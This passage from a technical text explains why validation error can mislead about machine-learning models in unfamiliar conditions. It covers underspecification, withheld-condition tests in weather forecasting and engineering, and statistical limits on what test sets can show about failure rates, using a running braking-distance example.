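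Applying the same miss rates to two datasets recorded with other cameras in other places raised the errors to about 10 points. The predictions were too pessimistic for one dataset and too optimistic for the other. A difference that the chosen features do not describe, such as a new camera, can therefore make the method unsafe as well as inaccurate.

Both tasks have binary outcomes, unlike regression. The robot succeeds or fails, and the network detects a pedestrian or misses one. An error in metres has no natural maximum that engineers could assume for an untested context, but they could instead predict the exceedance rate, since each stop either exceeds the limit or does not. If 5% of stops are on ice and they assume that all of these exceed the limit, the predicted rate is at least 5%. The tolerable rate in the braking example was 2 in 10,000, so they would have to test the estimator on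 ice or forbid its use there.

### Underspecification

The adding and multiplying networks fit the recorded stops equally well, so the validation error cannot show which is better on fast wet stops. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified when it can produce many models with similarly low held-out error. How the finished model behaves in new conditions then depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and other random steps in training.

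Underspecification is different from a conflict between the training data and the intended use. As an example of such a conflict, doctors sometimes mark suspicious skin lesions with ink before photographing them. A network trained on these photographs can lower its held-out error by detecting the ink, so repeated training runs should tend to produce the same fault. With underspecification, the faults differ from run to run.

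D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with a standard model of epidemics. Early in an outbreak, the number of infections grows at a rate of $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the daily transmission rate and $D$ the average number of days for which a person is infectious. Early case numbers determine only this difference. For example, $\beta=0.3$ with $D=10$ and $\beta=0.7$ with $D=2$ both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But the largest share of the population infected at one time is

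$$1-\frac{1+\ln(\beta D)}{\beta D}$$

which is 30% with $D=10$ and 4.5% with $D=2$. More measurements from the first weeks would hardly help to choose between them.

To look for the same effect in neural networks, they trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. On ordinary test images, the average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On strongly pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. The networks that did slightly better on ordinary images were not reliably better on the pixelated ones. The effect also depended on the type of change, as the standard deviation was only 0.3 points when they altered the brightness instead.

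Engineers cannot avoid this by training many networks and keeping the one with the lowest validation error. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports an experiment that split a test set in half. After long training, the seeds that did best on one half had almost no advantage on the other, so their lead was mostly luck even though both halves contained the same kind of data.

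D'Amour and colleagues also found underspecification in regression. They built 1,000 linear models that predict the pressure inside a person's eye, mainly from genetic data. Each model used a different selection of genetic variants from groups that tend to occur together and are therefore nearly interchangeable. The models had similar errors on British participants, but their errors varied much more on other participants. The rank correlation between errors on the two groups was only 0.135.

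Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025) later tested regression with neural networks in *BOOM*, although they compared different designs instead of different seeds. They evaluated 15 models on ten calculated properties of molecules. For each property, they withheld the molecules with the rarest values, which were mostly very high or very low, and trained on the rest. Even the best model had an average error three times as high on the withheld molecules as on ordinary test molecules. For heat capacity, most models had similar R squared values on ordinary molecules but very different ones on the withheld molecules.

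The models that did badly typically identified withheld molecules as unusual, but their predictions stayed within the range of the training data. A braking network with this fault would underestimate the distance on ice, because its predictions would barely exceed the longest distance it had been trained on.

More varied training data may reduce the problem. In *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real shifts, results varied only slightly more in new conditions (an average standard deviation of 2.6%) than in familiar ones (2.0%), leaving out two datasets with small test groups. *WILDS* suggests this may be because each training set came from several sources, such as different hospitals, and researchers could choose models using validation data from new conditions.

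Engineers can also build what they already know into a model. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) argues that low error on familiar data does not determine how a model behaves elsewhere, so the missing information has to come from another source. For example, a braking network designed around the stopping-distance formula would multiply the effects of speed and a wet road instead of adding them.

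### When better accuracy carries over

A model that does better on familiar data often does better in new conditions too, though. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models, mainly image classifiers, on both kinds of data. The new conditions included new photographs, satellite images from later years and wildlife pictures from other cameras. After they rescaled the accuracies, the relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy in new conditions was often close to a straight line, with an R squared of 0.997 for one set of new photographs and 0.984 for the satellite images.

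Results from networks tested after every epoch moved along the same line as training progressed. On those datasets, an improving validation curve indicated improvement in the new conditions too. This is the best evidence that the curve has some value beyond the distribution it was measured on.

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. An example belongs to class $y=+1$ or $y=-1$, and its inputs are $y\mu$ plus random noise of strength $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has an accuracy of

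$$\text{acc}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the new conditions, the signal $\mu$ shrinks or grows by a factor $\alpha$, the noise changes by a factor $\gamma$, and $\mu$ also moves in a random direction. With thousands of inputs, a random direction is almost at right angles to $\theta$ and barely affects the result. This leaves

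$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}})\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc})$$

for every classifier that was trained without information about the shift. If $\alpha=0.7$ and $\gamma=1$, an accuracy of 95% falls to 87.5% and one of 99% falls to 94.8%. The better classifier stays ahead because the task has become harder for both in the same way.

The linear relation fails when a shift affects some models much more than others. In the simple model, this can happen if the noise grows more in some directions than in others. Miller and colleagues checked this by adding noise to test images. The linear fit had an R squared of only 0.44 when the noise was equal in every direction, compared with 0.93 when it varied in the same pattern as the images. The relation also failed on a *WILDS* dataset of tissue samples, where the test samples came from a hospital absent from training. Models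 that were 95% accurate on samples from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on samples from the new one.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found that the relation can even reverse. They retrained the last layer of networks on the hospital data for one to ten epochs. As the number of epochs changed, accuracy on the familiar hospitals and on the new one usually moved in opposite directions. Four of five other datasets also showed inverse relations, of varying strength. They argue that earlier work missed such cases partly because it compared networks trained for the same number of epochs.

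Their explanation uses linear regression, and a version of it fits the braking example. Suppose the engineers add the speed at which the driver presses the pedal as an input. The network averages two estimates of the distance, giving a weight of $w$ to the one based on pedal speed and $1-w$ to the one based on physics. The physics estimate has a standard error of 2 m everywhere. The pedal estimate has one of 1 m for the test drivers, who all brake alike, but 5 m for customers. If the errors are independent and centred on zero, the mean squared errors are

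$$\text{MSE}_{\text{dev}}=4(1-w)^2+w^2\qquad \text{MSE}_{\text{service}}=4(1-w)^2+25w^2$$

Training gradually increases $w$, because the pedal estimate is the better one on the recorded stops:

| Weight on pedal speed | Root mean squared error, validation | Root mean squared error, service |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 m | 2.00 m |
| 0.2 | 1.61 m | 1.89 m |
| 0.5 | 1.12 m | 2.69 m |
| 0.8 | 0.89 m | 4.02 m |

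The validation error falls throughout, while the error in service falls slightly at first and then more than doubles. Early stopping would keep the network with a weight of 0.8. Teney and colleagues therefore describe validation on familiar data as poorly suited to early stopping in such cases.

Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the relation. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the type of object was correlated with the region. Without wrong labels, networks that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate on new data. When they added many wrong labels and the networks learned them all, the networks that were more accurate on familiar data did worse on new data. To fit wrong labels, a network has to rely on irrelevant details, which may do little harm until those details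 change. In simpler experiments, more training data made this worse.

When training ended before the networks had fitted every wrong label, the relation was weaker but still positive. Early stopping can therefore help when the main problem is noise, but it can choose the wrong checkpoint when the main problem is a misleading input like pedal speed. Engineers cannot tell from the validation curve which of these problems they have.

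The correlation studies mostly concern classification. In the molecular regression tests by Antoniuk and colleagues, better results on familiar data often did not carry over to the withheld molecules. Pretraining three large models on general chemical data reduced their average error on ordinary test molecules by 12 to 35%, but did not significantly reduce it on the withheld ones.

### Why a correct ranking is not enough

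Suppose two braking networks have MAEs of 2.1 and 2.6 m on the recorded roads, and 12 and 15 m on snow. The validation error ranks them correctly for snow, but neither is accurate enough to use there. The engineers would normally need measured stops on snow to work out how much the error grows, and they could use those stops to test the networks directly.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) estimates accuracy in new conditions without the correct answers, by measuring how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer. Where accuracy follows a straight line, agreement tends to follow almost the same line, so researchers can estimate the line from unlabelled images. The paper does not claim that this always works. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that a related method based on agreement had rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98 on two datasets with shifted images, but rank correlation measures only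 how well the method gets the order right.

These methods are for classifiers. Agreement among the braking networks would also be a poor guide to their accuracy on the icy morning, because they could all make the same large error.

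## Experiments that withheld whole conditions from training

Engineers can test a network on an unfamiliar condition by withholding one they have already recorded from training. In the braking example, they could train and validate the network on dry stops only, then measure its error on wet stops. The lowest point of the validation curve would fall from about 2.1 m to about 1.8 m, because the validation set would no longer contain the wet stops, which are harder to predict. But if the network predicted dry-road distances for wet roads, its estimate at 20 m/s would be about 18 m too short.

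Some of the most carefully controlled tests of this kind come from weather forecasting, which is also regression because the networks predict temperature, wind and pressure at points across the globe.

### Cyclones stronger than any in training

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) withheld strong tropical cyclones from FourCastNet's training data. This network predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, and forecasters feed each prediction back in to forecast several days ahead. The training data covered 1979 to 2015 and came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

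Lower air pressure at a cyclone's centre means a stronger storm. Sun and colleagues removed from the training data every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data and was roughly equivalent to removing all storms in Categories 3 to 5, the top three of the five strength classes. Because a smaller training set might itself harm the forecasts, they also trained a control version on a set of the same size, made by removing other samples at random and keeping all the strong storms. For two further versions, they removed the strong storms of only one ocean basin, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic.

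They trained every version five times from different random weights. They then tested each one on the 20 storms between 2018 and 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, a threshold that roughly corresponds to Category 5.

| Removed from training | Error on global weather | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Baseline | Fairly accurate, but consistently too weak |
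| Random samples without strong storms | Similar | About as good as with all the data |
| Strong storms everywhere | Similar | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| Strong storms in one basin | Similar | Storms in that basin intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |

The version trained without strong storms also matched the others on Category 1 and 2 storms. It predicted the paths of Category 5 storms about as well as the version trained on all the data, but it failed to predict their strength. When a forecast began with a storm that was already strong, the network predicted that the storm would weaken. A forecaster relying on it would have expected a moderate storm, and nothing in the output would have suggested an error.

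The training set still included storms outside the tropics, which often have pressure as low as that of the withheld cyclones. But these storms draw their energy mainly from temperature contrasts, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing moisture, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two types of storm. An engineer who checked only whether 970 hPa lay within the range of the training data would have wrongly concluded that the data covered Category 5 cyclones.

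Training on strong cyclones from another ocean helped, because cyclones work the same way in both places. For 3 of 13 storms in the Western Pacific, the version trained without that basin's strong storms did about as well as the version trained on everything. Sun and colleagues conclude that FourCastNet can transfer what it learns between regions but cannot extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones. They expect similar networks to share this limit, although they tested only one network and one type of extreme weather.

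Even a very simple system can show the same failure. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment with the three Lorenz equations, which produce chaotic motion. A network trained on the full range of the motion reproduced it almost perfectly, but when part of the range was removed from training, the network did very badly on that part.

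### Record-breaking weather

Retraining a forecasting network takes a lot of computation, so other researchers look for events that happen to fall outside the range of the training data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) took the highest and lowest values for each place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. In 2020, ERA5 values on land broke these records in 162,751 cases of heat, 32,991 of cold and 53,345 of wind, with each grid cell and time counted separately.

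Zhang and colleagues compared three networks, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The networks mostly had lower errors than HRES over the whole year, but HRES had lower errors on record-breaking weather at almost all forecast lengths. The networks underestimated heat records, and the shortfall grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a soft cap on the networks' forecasts near the most extreme value in the training data.

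Two replies appeared in October 2026. One of them, by Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, points out that a perfect forecast could show the same growing shortfall. A network trained on squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose July temperatures at some place are normally distributed with a mean of 25 °C and a standard deviation of 5 °C, and the best possible forecast $M$ explains 90% of the variance in the measured temperature $Y$. On days chosen because $Y$ exceeded a threshold $u$, the average shortfall is

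$$\mathbb{E}[Y-M\mid Y>u]=0.1\,\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Y>u]-25\big)$$

because on average a tenth of the excess heat on such days was unpredictable. Days above 40 °C average 41.4 °C, and the forecast for them is 1.6 °C too low. Days above 45 °C average 46.1 °C, and the forecast is 2.1 °C too low. HRES is a single simulation rather than an average, so it does not shrink towards the middle in this way. Zhang and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They repeated the comparison on cases where both GraphCast and HRES predicted a record, and HRES still did better.

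The choice of reference data also matters. Zhang and colleagues mainly measured the networks' errors against ERA5 and HRES's errors against the analysis that provides its starting conditions. Van Velthoven and colleagues used one reference for all the models, on a coarser grid. For two-day forecasts of heat and cold records in ERA5, all three networks had lower errors than HRES when measured against ERA5, but HRES had the lowest errors when measured against its own analysis. For wind records, HRES had lower errors with either reference.

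In the other reply, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two newer networks, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble (a set of simulations with slightly different starting conditions). These networks produce dozens of possible forecasts instead of one average. The researchers used the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. For forecasts of 2022 heat records made three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score was 24% lower than the physics ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% lower.

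Depending on the forecast length, 39 to 45% of the records were hotter than every simulation in the physics ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics ensemble's figure to between 9 and 16%, so its misses came largely from bias and too narrow a spread. The networks also did better when checked against weather station measurements, though results against ERA5 were mixed.

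Van Velthoven and colleagues tested forecasts further beyond the records, comparing four network ensembles with the physics ensemble on a score that counts both missed extremes and false alarms. For two-day heat forecasts, the networks scored 18 to 34% better at the level of the old record and 55 to 62% better at two standard deviations of the yearly maximum above it. But only 28 cases were that extreme, and almost all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The physics ensemble had predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. In the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's error was 18% higher than the physics ensemble's.

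These studies can help a weather service choose between forecasts, but they provide less evidence about extrapolation than the cyclone experiment does, because a record in one place may be ordinary weather elsewhere. Messori and colleagues cite the 2024 rainfall in Dubai, which was about twice the region's maximum in the training data. Two networks forecast it up to eight days ahead, and a later study attributes this to similar events in other regions.

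Some of the records may not have been new to the model, even locally. Wessel and colleagues defined records using the years up to 2017, but according to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the version of WeatherNext 2 that produced the archived 2022 forecasts had trained on data up to 2021. The version of GraphCast that Zhang and colleagues tested on 2020 had also trained on two extra years, which would have made its task easier, yet it still did worse than HRES. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation.

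Cyclone strength is still difficult to predict with newer networks, even when their training data includes strong storms. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, the network behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm positions better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. However, the peak winds it predicted at short and medium range tended to be too weak.

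### Generated storms and past climates

In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) report success with StormGen, a network that generates possible continuations of a rainstorm in southeast Texas from its first hours, so that engineers can test flood defences against them. In an ordinary comparison, its error after 24 hours was 0.29 mm of rain per hour, against 0.44 for an older method that relocates observed storms.

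They then withheld from training 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, and generated 32 continuations for each. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak intensity. This share did not fall systematically as the storms became more severe.

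Tsao and colleagues set StormGen to produce an extreme storm, which is guidance a forecaster would not have. However, they took the settings from the training data and gave the network no details of the withheld storm. The experiment therefore shows that the network can generate storms beyond its training range, but not that it could have predicted which storms would become extreme.

*Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test* (2026) examines a network that imitates a numerical ocean model. The test used a simulation of the climate 6,000 years ago, which has different patterns of surface wind and heat but few values far outside the training data. The network reproduced the large-scale patterns and seasonal changes but performed poorly in the ocean interior. Across several stages of training, a lower mean squared error did not guarantee better results for the ancient climate.

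### Batteries, bearings and boiling water

Engineers who predict equipment failure often have little data from unusual loads or temperatures, and many therefore build physical knowledge into their networks. Braun, Raible and Huber (2026), in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*, reviewed 212 studies of this approach, most of them on lithium-ion batteries and bearings. The studies consistently report that it is more accurate than conventional methods. Purely data-driven models have several known weaknesses, including poor generalisation, and the reviewers conclude that claims to have remedied some of them lack sufficient evidence.

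An invented example shows what we can learn by withholding a temperature from training. Suppose a battery lasts 1,000 charging cycles at 25 °C, and its life halves with every 10 °C of warming. One network joins the measured lives with straight lines and extends the last line beyond the data. Another has the halving rule built in. In the cold, a different process dominates. Charging can deposit metallic lithium inside the battery, and its life at 5 °C is only 800 cycles.

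| Withheld temperature | Temperatures in training | True life | Straight lines | Halving rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 °C | 25 and 45 °C | 500 | 625 | 500 |
| 55 °C | 25, 35 and 45 °C | 125 | 0 | 125 |
| 5 °C | 25, 35 and 45 °C | 800 | 2,000 | 4,000 |

The built-in rule is exact at 35 and 55 °C, where the same ageing process dominates. At 5 °C it makes the prediction worse, and in the dangerous direction. If the engineers had withheld only the high temperatures, they would have had good evidence for the rule without discovering the error at 5 °C.

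Nuclear engineers have a similar problem with critical heat flux, the rate of heating at which boiling water suddenly stops cooling a surface well. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has set up a benchmark for networks that predict it, with nearly 25,000 measurements in heated tubes from 59 sources (OECD/NEA, *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing*). The first phase included a blind test on withheld data (Iskhakov, 2025, *Aggregation of Published Non-Uniform Axial Power Data*). OECD/NEA (2025) also planned to compare interpolation with extrapolation in this phase, and to test unseen geometries in the second. In *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles*, Furlong, Salko and colleagues (2026) apply models trained on single tubes to a different geometry, the bundles of rods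 in which reactor fuel is arranged.

An earlier study, *On the prediction of critical heat flux* (2019), trained models on measurements at flow rates below a cutoff and tested them on measurements above it. The test set had between 197 and 1,365 measurements, depending on the cutoff. The hybrid models, in which a network corrects an existing prediction method such as a lookup table, did at least as well as the existing methods alone. But the existing methods were already valid for the high flow rates, as the study notes, so the hybrids had information about the withheld range.

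This could easily happen in the NEA benchmark too, because its measurements were used to build a standard lookup table in 2006. If engineers withhold the highest pressures and train a network to correct that table, the table still contains the withheld measurements. For a fair test, they would have to rebuild the table without those measurements.

### What separates success from failure

The networks did best when the training data contained the same physical process under other circumstances. Training on strong Atlantic cyclones helped them predict strong Pacific cyclones, but training on winter storms with equally low pressure did not. Whether a test requires interpolation or extrapolation therefore depends on more than the range of each input.

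Physical knowledge helps if it covers the process that matters in the withheld condition. HRES solves equations of atmospheric motion, which also apply beyond historical records. Adding a single physical law to a network may achieve much less. In real cyclones, the wind is roughly in balance with the pressure differences and the Earth's rotation. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet violated this balance near the storm centre whether or not it had trained on strong storms. They therefore attribute its failure mainly to missing examples, and doubt that enforcing the balance would be enough.

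Simulated data can supply the missing examples, and Zhang and colleagues recommend them for training. If engineers add simulated icy stops and the braking network then does well on real ice, the network is better, but the result shows that the simulation was realistic enough, not that the network can extrapolate. Weather networks already depend on simulation to some extent, since they rely on physics-based models for their training data, starting conditions and benchmarks (*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, 2026).

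### Designing a test

To test the braking network on a withheld condition, the engineers could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the condition by something known before the outcome, such as the road surface. If they chose the stops with the longest measured distances, even a perfect network would appear to underestimate them.
2. Remove the condition from everything that shapes the network, including the validation set, simulations, lookup tables and any data used for pretraining. Sun and colleagues also removed the two time steps before each strong storm, because training used them together.
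3. Train a control network on a set of the same size that still contains the condition.
4. Choose the checkpoint using only the remaining conditions. In service, nobody will have validation data for an unknown condition.
5. Repeat the training with several random seeds, since networks with the same validation error can behave differently in new conditions.
6. Report the errors on familiar and withheld conditions separately, with their direction and the exceedance rate.

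Suppose the network trained without the 800 wet stops has an MAE of 1.8 m on dry roads and 15 m on wet roads, while the control, trained without 800 dry stops instead, has an MAE of 1.8 m on dry roads and 4.8 m on wet roads. The extra error of roughly 10 m on wet roads then comes from the missing condition, not the smaller training set.

The 15 m error indicates how badly a network built this way can fail on a condition missing from its training data. The error on another missing condition could be larger or smaller. The engineers would normally train the final network on all their data, including the wet stops, so 15 m is not that network's error on wet roads.

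Withholding several conditions in turn gives only weak evidence about the next one. If $k$ conditions are tested and the new condition is a random draw from the same population, the chance that it produces a larger error than any of them is $1/(k+1)$. With four conditions this is 20%, and reducing it to 1% would take 99. These figures understate the risk, because the test drivers recorded the roads and weather they could easily reach rather than a random sample.

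None of these tests would cover the icy morning. The engineers cannot withhold ice, because they never recorded any stops on it. They can learn little about it from the wet-road test, because wet roads, unlike ice, change the rain sensor's reading. They could learn from accident reports and drivers from colder countries that ice belongs on their list, but they would still have to measure stops on it.

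## What a separate test set can guarantee

The engineers in the braking example set aside 1,000 test stops, which they do not use to make any decisions. Once the network is final, they run it on these stops and average the errors. This average has no selection bias, and they can calculate a confidence interval for it, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability.

All such guarantees rest on three assumptions. The engineers must fix the network before they see any test result. The test stops must be independent of each other, so 500 stops from one car provide much less evidence than 500 independent stops. The test stops must also come from the same distribution as the stops in service. If the engineers dislike the result and retrain the network, the first assumption no longer holds, and EASA warns that they may then need a new test set.

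### How precisely a test set measures the average error

Suppose the engineers want to know the MAE to within 0.2 m with 99% confidence, and the absolute errors have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1.6 m. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent errors is approximately normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. A normal variable lies within 2.576 standard deviations of its mean 99% of the time, so the engineers need

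$$n=\left(\frac{2.576\,\sigma}{0.2}\right)^2=\left(\frac{2.576\times1.6}{0.2}\right)^2\approx425\text{ stops}$$

Hoeffding's inequality makes no approximation. It holds for any number of stops and any distribution of errors, provided that every error lies between 0 and a cap $B$. With $\hat R$ for the measured MAE and $R$ for the true one,

$$P\big(|\hat R-R|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{B^2}\right)$$

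If no error can exceed 50 m, setting the right-hand side to 0.01 gives $n=50^2\ln(200)/(2\times0.2^2)$, or about 166,000 stops, which is 390 times as many.

Most of the gap comes from the spread of the errors. Hoeffding's inequality has to cover the worst case, in which half of the errors are 0 and the other half are 50 m. The standard deviation is then 25 m instead of 1.6 m. The number of stops needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, which accounts for a factor of 244. The remaining factor of 1.6 comes from the inequality's use of a simple upper limit where the central limit theorem uses the normal curve. For the engineers' 1,000 test stops, the central limit theorem gives a margin of 0.13 m, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 2.6 m, which is more than the MAE.

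The smaller figure is unreliable when large errors are rare. Suppose one stop in 200 produces an error of 50 m and the others behave as before. The true MAE is then 2.34 m, but 12% of test sets with 425 stops contain none of the large errors. With such a test set, the engineers would measure a standard deviation of about 1.6 m and typically report an MAE of 2.1 m, plus or minus 0.2 m, which excludes the true value. The real standard deviation is 3.7 m, so they would need about 2,300 stops, but they could not tell this from their sample. If the errors are so heavy-tailed that their variance is infinite, the usual central limit theorem does not apply at any sample size.

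The empirical Bernstein inequality is a compromise that uses both the cap and the measured standard deviation. With a cap of 50 m and a measured standard deviation of 1.6 m, it requires about 5,600 stops and remains valid even if rare large errors are missing from the sample. The cap must be a real limit on the error, because if engineers simply count every larger error as 50 m, the guarantee covers only the capped average.

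Similar reasoning gives a guarantee for the validation curve. If the engineers trained the network once and used the 1,000 validation stops only to draw the curve, the hundred checkpoints do not depend on those stops. For all hundred points to be accurate with 99% confidence, each needs 99.99% confidence, which raises the multiplier from 2.576 to 3.89 and the margin from 0.13 to 0.20 m. The 2.1 m at epoch 40 is therefore correct to within about 0.2 m, even though the engineers picked the lowest point. A separate test set matters much more after a long search in which each validation result influenced the next network, because the checkpoints then depend on the validation stops.

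### What zero exceedances prove

A safety requirement usually limits how often large errors occur, and here a test set can give a guarantee without any assumption about the shape of the distribution. Each test stop either exceeds the error limit or does not. If the true exceedance rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no exceedance in $n$ independent stops is $(1-p)^n$. The engineers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate for which this chance is below 5%. The borderline rate satisfies

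$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients.

The table shows how many stops without an exceedance are necessary, and how long they would take if test drivers recorded 200 a day:

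| Rate to be shown, with 95% confidence | Stops without an exceedance | Time at 200 stops a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 41,000 years |

The braking network must not underestimate the distance by more than 10 m in more than 2 of 10,000 emergency stops. To show that it meets this limit, the engineers need 15,000 emergency stops without such an error. With their 1,000 test stops, they could at best show a rate below 3 in 1,000, which is 15 times the limit. If one such error occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and they need about 23,700 stops in total.

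A good network can easily fail this test. Network A, with its bell-shaped errors, makes 73 dangerous underestimates per million stops, well under the limit of 200. In 15,000 stops it would make 1.1 on average, and its chance of making none is only 33%. To give it a 90% chance of passing while keeping 95% confidence that a bad network fails, the engineers would have to plan for about 72,000 stops and accept up to eight dangerous underestimates.

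*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule because the result becomes more pessimistic as engineers combine more rates. Suppose a car has ten such networks, and each passes 15,000 independent tests. Adding the ten upper limits of 2 in 10,000 gives 20 in 10,000. But if the true rates add up to $s$, the chance that none of the 150,000 tests produces an exceedance is about $e^{-15{,}000s}$. The engineers can therefore set an upper limit of 2 in 10,000 on the sum, a tenth of the total from adding the separate limits.

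### Why tests cannot show very low failure rates

Aviation rules require far lower failure rates than the braking example does. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours for civil aircraft. They consider this reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

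Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate how long it would take to test a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system at that limit fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Engineers would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure if they tested one copy, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once. A single failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

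Correcting faults during the test does not help enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive an input and can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with ten inputs per second needs over a million years of testing, but one with a single input per day needs only 1.3 years. The braking requirement is testable for a similar reason. Emergency stops happen once in 1,000 hours, so 15,000 of them represent 15 million hours of driving. But each test takes the engineers longer than a tenth of a second, because someone has to make the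 stop and measure it. Butler and Finelli also note that checking an answer often takes longer than computing it.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, in which observers start with a belief about the failure rate $\lambda$ and update it as evidence arrives. Suppose they initially favour no rate over any other, and the system then runs for a time $t_0$ without failing. The probability density of $\lambda$ becomes $t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}$, and the chance of surviving a further time $t$ is

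$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}\,d\lambda=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, this probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, and about a one in 1,000 chance of surviving the next million. The same is approximately true if we count stops instead of hours.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at their earlier paper and say that its basic message is still valid, although faster computers have made very long simulated tests possible. These tests raise other doubts, including whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. They also say that the level of reliability that engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and on the evidence they can collect, and reject the common reading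 that their paper set a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 takes a similar position. It highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding level but notes that extremely high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Can earlier evidence shorten the test?

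Engineers usually know before a test how they built the network and how similar ones have performed. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for using such knowledge openly, because supposedly neutral starting beliefs can lead to conflicting conclusions. For example, setting the starting-belief parameter in Littlewood and Strigini's general formula for survival to 1 gives the even chance above, while another common choice, ½, gives 71% for the same evidence.

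Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, propose a cautious version of this approach, known as conservative Bayesian inference. The engineers state only what they can justify, such as a confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most $\epsilon$. The method then assumes the least favourable starting belief that is compatible with this statement. If the requirement is a rate of at most $p$, the least favourable belief puts a probability of $\theta$ on a rate of exactly $\epsilon$ and the remaining probability on a rate just above $p$. After $n$ tests without failure, the remaining doubt is

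$$P(\text{rate}>p)=\frac{(1-\theta)\,e^{-np}}{\theta\,e^{-n\epsilon}+(1-\theta)\,e^{-np}}$$

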